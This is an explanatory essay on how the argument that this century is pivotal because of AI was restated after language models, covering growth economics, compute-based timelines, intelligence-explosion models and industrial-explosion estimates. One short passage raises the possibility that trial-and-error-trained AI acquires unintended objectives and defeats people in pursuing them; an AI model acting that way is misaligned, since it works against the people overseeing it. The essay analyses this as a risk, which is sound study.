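# How the case for a pivotal century was restated after large language models, 2023 to 2026

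## The 2021 argument for a most important century, and what language models changed

The pivotal-century thesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) gives this century an unusually large, perhaps unmatched, influence on the whole future. Its best-known statement is *The "most important century" blog post series*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. By 2021 Open Philanthropy was already basing large funding decisions on something like the thesis. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that nobody had written the reasoning down in one place where a sceptic could attack it, which he tried to do in the series.

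After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and more capable systems followed, proponents began to base the thesis mainly on AI systems that could do AI research. Their forecast dates are now years away, whereas Karnofsky's were decades away. Their main opponents expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Both sides still debate questions that the 2021 series raised.

In that series, Karnofsky made four claims. Economic growth has sped up over history and cannot continue at today's rate for long. AI that automates innovation could make growth speed up again. Estimates of computing power suggest that such AI will probably arrive this century. The resulting world could last for a very long time. He concluded that there is "a good chance" that this century people will develop technologies after which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events, and that whatever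 replaces them will fill the galaxy with stable civilisations for billions of years. He thought it very unclear whether this would be good or bad. He considered the century important because the change could go many different ways and people now living have the last chance to influence it.

### Growth, and the loop behind it

For about the first 99% of human history, the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year. Since the industrial revolution it has grown by more than 2%. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky asked how long the present rate could last. At 2% a year, the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02⁸²⁰⁰, or roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present size. The galaxy probably holds fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

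Some readers objected that growth need not use up matter, since people can keep finding better things to do with the same atoms. Karnofsky replied on Cold Takes with a second calculation. He assumed that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy became a person enjoying a full year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that value in about 9,150 years. Karnofsky defined 2% growth as 2% more of whatever people really value. Official growth figures could keep rising at that rate for longer if they overstate growth in this sense, but he left that dispute for another time.

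If the present growth rate cannot last, the economy could stagnate, collapse, or grow even faster and reach physical limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years. Karnofsky took the possibility of acceleration seriously because of what seems to have driven growth in the past.

Economists usually treat output as depending on labour, capital (machines, energy and so on) and productivity, which is how much a given amount of labour and capital yields. People supply labour and also have the ideas that raise productivity. This can create a loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas yield more resources, and more resources feed more people, so the growth rate itself rises. Karnofsky illustrated the loop in *The Duplicator* with a toy example. Two people live on two units of food, and each has an idea that doubles the harvest, giving eight units,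 which feed eight people. Each of the eight then has an idea that raises the harvest by only half, but together their ideas bring it to about 205 units. Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but growth still speeds up if the population grows faster than the difficulty does.

The feedback loop between resources and population broke a couple of hundred years ago. In what historians call the demographic transition, families that became richer stopped having more children and eventually had fewer. Extra output then raised incomes and no longer increased the number of people working on new ideas the way it once had. Growth settled at a steady few percent a year.

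Researchers disagree about how well this story fits the historical data. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to the long record of growth, and extended forward, the curve reaches infinity this century. An infinite economy is a mathematical abstraction, which can be read as growth that speeds up until something physical stops it. Karnofsky did not expect that outcome by default, because the loop had broken. He also gave the growth argument a more modest role than its prominence suggests. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he explained that his main objection to the thesis had for years been that it sounded crazy, and that he used the history of growth to answer that objection. That history makes an extraordinary century less surprising, but it is not evidence that any particular machine will work, and a reader who doubts Roodman's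 curve can still accept the claims about AI.

### Machines in place of people

The Duplicator is a device from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of a person. Karnofsky used it to isolate the one thing that would repair the loop, a way of turning resources directly into more minds. In his example, a hundred people make one unit of output each, every ten units can produce one more copy, and the first year's ideas raise productivity by 5%. The population grows by 10% that year and can grow by 10.5% the next, because each person then makes 1.05 units. The growth rate keeps rising, and the numbers soon become too large for the spreadsheet. When Karnofsky held population growth at a constant rate, the same spreadsheet could simulate about a thousand years without trouble.

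AI could have the same effect as the Duplicator. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky described a hypothetical system, or collection of systems, that could do everything people now do to advance science and technology. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". Computers already helped with innovation in 2021, but people remained the bottleneck, and their number grows slowly. PASTA could copy itself, run at different speeds and look for cheaper ways to make more PASTA, so more resources would once again produce more minds.

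PASTA is one form of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It may fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though authors define AGI differently. Karnofsky preferred the narrower idea because he thought it was enough for his conclusion. He also thought his conclusion did not require an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly becomes more capable by improving AI, because PASTA systems only as good as people at making more PASTA would be enough to create a feedback loop. Later writers changed this part of the argument by making the automation of AI research central to it.

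The same essay warns that developers would probably build such systems by trial and error, rewarding good results without knowing much about how the systems worked inside. A system that learned to get good results might also acquire objectives its designers never intended. If it were capable enough, it might defeat people in pursuing them, and the century would still be pivotal.

### Dates from computing power

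In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system to do what a human brain does, and when someone could afford that much. According to Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, this "biological anchors" method gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning that it was as likely as not to arrive by then.

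Karnofsky based his timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, mainly on Ajeya Cotra's report, which she wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he drew figures of about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100 from the report. He made his own estimates slightly more cautious because he thought a claim this large carried a burden of proof.

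Karnofsky based his dates on when developers could afford enough computation. In 2021, training a system ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days or months to attempt once would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. On Cotra's projections, a developer could afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing by 2060. By 2100, it would be affordable to perform as many computations as all animal brains have over the history of evolution. Karnofsky argued that it would be somewhat surprising if nobody had found a way by then. He could sympathise with someone who put the chance by 2060 as low as 25% or as high as 75%, but had trouble understanding anyone outside that range.

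All of this treats computing power as the main obstacle. Developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a system a huge number of attempts at the task that matters. Karnofsky acknowledged that this last requirement might be too difficult to meet for something like scientific research. He also pointed out that AI forecasting had no established body of experts, so there was no expert consensus for or against his view.

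### Why the result might last

A burst of growth would not by itself settle the distant future, so Karnofsky also relied on lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. His main example, in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, was a society of digital people, which are detailed software simulations of human beings. He thought PASTA could quickly lead to such technology.

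Human regimes fall partly because rulers die and circumstances change. Digital people need not age, and their surroundings need not wear out. Whoever controlled the software could also program it for stability, for example by having it block any attempt to remove the ruler or restore an earlier state. Outsiders could still attack the computers, but after a long expansion into space those computers might be light-years from anyone who wanted to. The same methods could permanently protect basic rights or keep a dictator in power, and Karnofsky thought that the early arrangements might decide which. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no in-depth technical report behind it.

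### From ChatGPT to long-running agents

When Karnofsky wrote, the best-known AI system of the kind that now dominates the field was GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. GPT-3 is a language model, which continues a piece of text by repeatedly calculating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. It contains a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that start at random values. During training, a computer runs the network on enormous amounts of text and, after each prediction, adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more probable. The network learns a good deal of grammar and history without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the text. Karnofsky compared GPT-3's output to the speech of someone who thinks for no more than a second about each word.

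On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model further trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Anyone could use it through a web page. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was much better at exams, programming and following complicated instructions, and it could take images as well as text. Both models still answered immediately, one word at a time.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Developers give it problems, often in mathematics or programming, whose answers a computer can check, and they reinforce working that leads to correct answers. The trained model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and it generally does better with more computing time per question. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened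 With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, treats the arrival of reasoning models as one of only two sharp changes in the trend of AI progress. The change appears in models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

An agent is a language model, today nearly always a reasoning model, that runs in a loop with tools. A person sets a goal, and the model writes a command, such as opening a file, running a program or searching the web. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. This repeats until the job is finished or the model gets stuck. Coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, came into wide use in 2025. This method works well for programming because an agent can run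 its code and see whether it fails.

Agents that work for hours or days at a stretch, sometimes in large teams, arrived in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective put time horizons at the time in the range of hours, close to a day. By the end of the year, the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI research is largely writing code and running experiments on computers, so proponents of the thesis could now start their argument from systems in daily use, rather than from the history of economic growth and a fictional machine from a comic strip, as Karnofsky had.

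### What any version of the thesis needs

Whether an author starts from economic history or from coding agents, a complete argument for a pivotal century needs four claims:

1. AI comes soon. Transformative AI arrives within the period in question, which for Karnofsky meant by 2100 and for later writers often means within a few years.
2. Change is fast. Once such AI exists, it transforms the world in years or at most a few decades.
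3. The effects last. How the change goes fixes important features of the world for a very long time.
4. Action now matters. People alive today can alter the outcome, and can tell well enough which actions would improve it.

The claims are largely separate, and evidence for one may do little to support the next. AI could arrive soon but spread so slowly that many generations help shape the result. Change could also be fast but leave the world as unsettled as it is now, in which case this century would be dramatic without deciding very much. Or the outcome could last, but nobody now living could steer it.

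Karnofsky was most hesitant about that last possibility. In his summary on Cold Takes, he wrote that many actions might make matters better or worse, and that it is hard to say which. So he ended the series with a "Call to Vigilance", asking readers to take robustly good steps today and otherwise to put themselves in a position to act later.

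## The argument from AI systems that do AI research

Karnofsky's PASTA would have automated all of science and technology. The argument that has since replaced it initially requires only AI systems that can do AI research. Suppose such a system finds a way to run the same model with half the computation. The company that owns it can then run twice as many copies on the chips it already has, or use the saving to train a more capable model. Either way, it has a stronger research workforce, which should find the next improvement sooner. None of this requires the world economy to grow or a new factory to open first.

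The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but disagree with him. Progress could still slow down even if machines did all the research, either because each improvement makes the next one harder to find or because research runs short of something AI cannot supply. Much of the work since 2023 has gone into stating the conditions under which Good would be right.

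AI systems could supply a very large research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day. In one test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies now employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a human expert would need about as much computing power as today's systems do. It does not estimate how much work these researchers would get done.

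### From computing power to research

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, was an early attempt to quantify the loop. He started from Cotra's biological-anchors method, in which algorithms and chips improve at a steady rate whatever anyone does. Davidson instead made progress depend on how much money and labour go into research, and had AI systems supply some of that labour well before they could supply all of it.

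Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He measured the gap between the two in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles. His best guess was that the second kind of AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, though he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible.

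In a simple version of the model, where people do all the research, effective compute grows about threefold a year and it takes eight years to cover that distance. Modeling human investment more carefully, with more of its bottlenecks, lengthened this to about twelve years. When Davidson then let AI take over research tasks as it became capable of them, the time fell to five years. Finally, he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities and got a median of about three years. Some of that last reduction came from allowing that AI research might be easier to automate than other work.

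The loop therefore starts well before full automation. Davidson guessed that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast once AI could automate 20% of its cognitive work, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40%. He defined AGI as AI that can perform roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He expected AI far better than people at all of those tasks to follow within a year, unless people chose to go slower, which he thought they should. AGI would multiply the effort going into software by more than ten, and software was already doubling in quality about once a year.

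With the same assumptions about how much compute it would take to train AGI, these changes also moved the median date to 2043 in Davidson's model, ten years earlier than in Cotra's. If AGI arrived by 2100, Davidson gave about a one in four chance that the step from 20% to 100% would take less than a year, and a one in five chance that it would take more than ten. The model assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and it leaves out data shortages and delays in deploying new systems.

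### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Davidson's 2023 model still relied on better chips and bigger budgets. In 2025, in work for Forethought, a research organisation, he and others considered the harder case of progress without more hardware. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, which he wrote with Daniel Eth, asks whether better software alone could sustain a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. AI 2027, a detailed scenario from the same year, also includes such a loop.

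The usual model for this question comes from the economics of innovation. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and R for the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures what extra effort brings. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. If it is lower, they duplicate some of each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a given amount of effort can produce.

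With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same while A rises, so growth slows. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of past progress in software, including Eth and Davidson's, suggest that it would indeed slow without some further feedback. Full automation could provide that feedback. If software twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, R rises in step with A, and the equation becomes

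growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

with a different constant. Growth now speeds up if λ is larger than β. Writers on the subject usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Above 1 the loop accelerates, and below 1 it fades.

If β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes a year, then with λ at 1.2, and so r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. The tenth takes three and a half months, and all ten take less than six years. With λ at 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before, the tenth takes three and a half years, and all ten take about twenty. Software ends up about a thousand times better in both cases, but by then it is improving four times as fast as at the start in the first case and only a quarter as fast in the second.

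Taken literally, the first case fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years. Computers have physical limits, so r must fall below 1 at some point, and the size of the explosion depends on how much software can improve before then. To estimate that limit in a second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden drew on interviews in which people guessed how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. In a later discussion, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than their simulation allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

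### What the estimates of r rest on

There are few estimates of r. Chan and colleagues rely on a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three include values below 1, so the data for those areas are compatible with a loop that fades.

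Such figures require a measure of effort and a measure of progress. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. This count is wrong if they defined an area too narrowly and left out neighbouring fields that contributed, or too broadly and included people who did not. Existing estimates measure progress by training efficiency, which is how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level. The loop, however, depends on more or better researchers. Software that needs less computation to run directly gives a company more of them, but software that needs less computation to train gives it a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a proportional gain and call the assumption potentially questionable.

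A more serious difficulty is that computing power grew very fast over the same years. Some new algorithms, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, bring much larger gains when training compute is plentiful. If growing compute made part of the progress possible, the historical r is too high for the software-only argument, which assumes a fixed stock of chips. There are also errors in the other direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better ways of using tools. And if one brilliant researcher can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot, a more capable model adds more to research than the proportional assumption allows.

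Using Ho and Whitfill's averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data. Because it starts from today's pace, it also omits any jump when millions of AI researchers first start work.

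The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is oddly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make software improve 2.6 times as fast, although one would expect crowding to push λ below 1. This might be another sign that the estimates credit researchers with gains that came from compute. The pace of the acceleration also depends on the difference between λ and β, not just their ratio, r. If λ were 0.7 and β 0.5, r would still be 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up would take more than two and a half years. A published r above 1 is therefore better evidence about whether progress would accelerate than about whether anyone would have time to react.

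Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach, which does not assume that AI has already replaced every researcher. They add up the ways in which better software leads to still better software, through more capable AI or by other means. This feedback loop sustains itself if a 1% improvement in software raises the amount of new improvement per month by more than 1%, with human labour and compute held fixed. They put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Judging by the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that the present gain is about 9% and rising.

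This literature is small, and a small group of people wrote it. Davidson and Eth co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and prominent academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates above 1 and also worked with Cunningham. He and Cheryl Wu made the main attempt to measure what could stop the loop.

### Experiments, stubborn tasks and training time

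AI systems doing research would need chips to test their ideas. Critics of the software-only argument think that an enormous AI workforce would soon run short of computing power for experiments. Proponents answer that more thought can replace some experiments, since careful researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out how far labour can replace compute.

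Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when σ is below 1, it can do so only up to a point. If σ is 0.5, labour and compute count equally, and compute is fixed, tripling the labour raises research effort by half. Multiplying the labour by a million raises effort to just under double, a limit that no amount of labour can reach.

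In that situation, r > 1 is no longer enough. Extra AI researchers soon add almost nothing, so growth keeps speeding up only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They think the plausibility of a software-only explosion depends largely on σ.

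Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes, and on this reading the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58. But the largest models also grew enormously, and a researcher who has to test ideas at close to full size needs more compute for every test. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second model, which counts the experiments of near-frontier size that a company can afford, and got a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which more researchers without more experiments would add nothing.

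Both numbers are weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second model, this ratio determines how many large experiments a company can run, so the assumption fixes one of the two quantities whose relationship the model is supposed to measure. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the crucial value of 1, though only by about one standard error.

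More efficient algorithms do not by themselves remove the bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion, and the number of full-size experiments stays the same. Learning from smaller experiments does help, since a company that can draw reliable conclusions from runs a thousandth the size of its largest can do a thousand times as many. But each such improvement helps only for a time, so AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller runs. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and that more research could plausibly improve the method. They also grant that small runs may show little about what works at ever larger sizes, and they regard the question as unsettled.

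Some parts of research may take longer to automate than others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks in which doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing too little of another. Better technology lets the same chips do more AI research, and it also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The loop cannot keep going without the second effect, because a company with ever more copies of an AI that cannot choose a research direction would soon be waiting for the few people who can. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it is not a reply to Whitfill and Wu. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last.

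New models also take time to train. The largest training runs can last three months or more, and adding researchers does not by itself shorten them. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of software quality would take only about 2.6 months. For progress to continue at that pace, each new model would have to be more than one doubling better than the last, or companies would have to find gains that do not require training a new model from scratch. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient training can shorten the run. It is unclear how far either can go, and there is no direct evidence on how much training time would slow progress.

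### Loops through chips

AI could also improve the hardware. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish explosions by how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI itself. In a software explosion, AI improves only the programs, data and training methods. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it takes over chip production as well, which would probably require robots in the factories.

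The software loop is the fastest to start, because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, while a better chip design must first be manufactured and new production capacity can take years to build. The hardware loops would therefore begin more gradually, but Davidson and colleagues think they could eventually become very fast too, even if the software loop never started or soon stalled. So even if the compute objection is right about software, the bottleneck might only postpone an explosion by years, because a company that lacked the compute for more experiments could resume progress when more and better chips arrived.

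The type of explosion also affects who would gain from it. A software explosion could happen inside one company, and would probably concentrate power in that company or in one country. A full-stack explosion would need many industries in many countries, and would spread its benefits more widely.

### Resting the case on one industry

The argument needs recent evidence about how quickly algorithms have improved, how many people worked on them and how much compute they used. It does not depend on how fast the world economy grew before the industrial revolution. Its mathematics still comes from growth economics, and its feedback loop is recognisably the one in Karnofsky's *The Duplicator*, except that better software, instead of better harvests, supports a larger population of researchers. AI companies could settle much of the argument by publishing figures they already have or could collect.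 Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending divides between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

But the argument has to extend a result from one industry to the rest of the world, because AI that automates only AI research, unlike PASTA, must then become good at everything else. AI research is an unusually convenient place to start because an agent can quickly measure the effect of a change. In biology, it may have to wait for a slow, expensive experiment whose result is hard to interpret.

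Cunningham and colleagues model this difference by separating narrow from broad capabilities. An AI system might improve rapidly at the optimisation problems that AI researchers set it but much more slowly at most other valuable work. The loop could then accelerate by every measure the industry uses while other work sped up much less. AI might also improve quickly at some kinds of algorithmic research and not at others, in which case the loop itself would stall.

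Even AI that could do everything would take time to spread. Davidson's median for the growth of capabilities was three years, but he expected actual use to take about ten years to rise from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided that AI systems did what people intended. He thought workers and organisations would resist being replaced, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions even to systems that had proved safe. He expected much less delay inside AI research, where companies have a strong incentive to use their best systems immediately.

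## The argument that a century of progress could fit into a decade

Faster progress in AI would transform the rest of the world only if AI also sped up other kinds of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that it would, and that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. This is the broadest restatement of the pivotal-century thesis, covering subjects from drug discovery to the ownership of asteroids, and it does not depend on the software feedback loop.

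Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford and Forethought, had earlier argued against the idea that we live at an unusually important time. He reasoned that any given moment is unlikely to be the crucial one and that the pace of technology had been steady for a century. He told 80,000 Hours that he then kept an informal tally of predictions, and that people who reasoned from the details of a process, such as the early spread of COVID or the growth of AI training, had done better than people who expected broad trends to continue. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, mostly do not share his present view.

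### Two growth rates

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. AI research effort grows much faster, for two reasons. Running a model of a given quality gets about ten times cheaper each year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about four cents. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply these two rates to estimate that the number of AI researchers of a fixed quality could grow 25-fold a year.

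They describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, comparing 2,400% with 4%. The ratio falls to about 80 if one compares doubling times, since AI effort would double in under three months and human effort in about eighteen years.

Even growth this fast matters little while AI contributes almost nothing. If AI supplied 1% as much research effort as people do, 25-fold annual growth in its contribution would increase the total by about a quarter in the first year and more than fivefold in the second. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore start their calculation at parity, the point where AI adds as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. In 2025 they thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one. Their decade of rapid progress begins soon after parity, perhaps a few years later.

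They do not assume that present trends continue throughout that decade. In their conservative scenario, training runs have already stopped growing for lack of electrical power, and there is no software feedback loop. The aggressive scenario includes the loop, which they consider about as likely as not.

| Growth over the decade after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | none | 1,000-fold |
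| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Compute for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Total AI research effort | about 10 million-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative total is fivefold growth a year. A later passage conflicts with the table, giving ten billion for what seems to be the same scenario. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* was announced online with the claim that the result holds even if growth in compute stops completely. In the table, only training compute stops growing, and the computing power for running models still doubles every year.

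### How much research a century takes

To estimate how much progress research effort produces, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the growth equation from the software argument to technology across the whole economy. From historical data they take λ = 0.75 for the effect of extra researchers and β = 2.4 for how quickly ideas get harder to find. These values give an r of only about 0.3, so progress in general technology does not sustain itself and is limited by the supply of researchers.

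If that supply grows steadily, technology settles at a growth rate of λ/β times the growth in researchers. With 4% more researchers a year, that gives 1.25%. A century of progress in a decade requires ten times as much, or 12.5% a year. The calculation then has two steps:

1. Research effort must rise 21.5-fold at the start, because 21.5^0.75 is 10.
2. It must then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years this multiplies it by another 29.

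Together these come to about a 620-fold increase in effort. A sudden 21.5-fold jump is unrealistic, and without it effort has to double every year, or grow roughly a thousandfold over the decade. In the conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold, which by their calculation would bring more than 300 years of progress.

A margin this wide can absorb some large errors. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that halving the computing power needed to train a model also halves the computing power needed to run one. One of the calculations in their footnotes is less favourable, with training having to become four times as efficient before the computing power needed to run a model halves. On that conversion, the 10,000-fold gain in algorithms yields only 100 times as many researchers, and the conservative total drops to about 100,000, which is still plenty. But if the computing power available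 for running models stopped growing as well, the total would be 100, far below what they need. The claim that all growth in compute could stop therefore depends on the more favourable conversion, and on algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year for a decade with no larger training runs to develop them on.

### Experiments, trials and construction

The argument depends most on the assumption that thinking can replace everything else in research. But researchers also have to grow cells, build pilot plants and wait for patients to get better. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI might invent thousands of remarkable drugs, but that these would still have to go through human trials and regulators. An ideal trial of how childhood diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years.

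MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust for this. Labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in the United States, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. If physical inputs do not grow at all, the two steps above require an increase of about 7,400-fold instead of 620-fold. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase.

However, the formula behind this allowance lets extra thinking make up for any shortage of experiments, because it sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1. Even for AI research, where experiments run on computers, Whitfill and Wu could not rule out a value near zero, at which extra thinking could barely make up for missing experiments. Replacing experiments with thinking is unlikely to be easier in chemistry and medicine.

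A footnote in the paper describes a model suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which AI researchers quickly finish all the work that can run in parallel and then wait for experiments that must follow one another. Each tenfold increase in researchers then adds the same amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort makes technology grow about 13 times as fast as now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear", particularly once ideas also get harder to find. Technology reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, the same formula gives an average of about seven times today's pace, or some 70 years of progress in ten.

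They give three reasons for still thinking that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. First, progress is an average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a standstill in medicine or particle physics. Second, abundant AI thinking would make experiments far more productive. It would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the best experiments, and companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories and move people into running them. Third, AI systems doing research could have abilities that no person has, such as expertise in many fields at once or the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes of work on one problem.

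The second reason is the strongest, because it bears directly on how much each experiment yields. The first is true of an average but supports the wider argument less, because many of the dangers and benefits that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe come from physical technologies, including engineered viruses, drones and spacecraft, which a burst of progress in mathematics would not deliver. They also note that a field can shrink as a share of the economy even as it becomes much more productive, so the average rises less than one would expect. Progress in mathematics has come early, and in August *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) already cited original AI proofs on long-standing open problems.

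### Factories that build factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a large, sustained rise in the pace of invention a technology explosion. They expect it to set off an industrial explosion, in which physical production also grows faster and faster. Until now, a country that kept adding machines eventually ran out of people to operate them. If AI can control robots that do nearly all skilled manual work, factories can produce their own workforce, along with power plants and chips for more AI. In their example, an automated factory takes two years to build a copy of itself, and three quarters of such factories are doing so at any time. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years.

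*The industrial explosion*, a separate essay, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which according to the essay could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robot factories copy themselves about once a year. The third is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the scale of molecules.

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), checked the yearly figure against US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated that an economy with no human workers, using the production methods of 2017, would double about once a year, or in under two years once construction delays are included. Today people consume about four fifths of output, partly because an extra factory would have nobody to staff it. An automated economy could put most of its output into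 growth.

This rate applies to an economy that already has its robots. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, because there are few robots now and the machine tools for making them are scarce. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, a shortage of precision gearing limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times present output. Production of robots of all kinds has been doubling about every three years.

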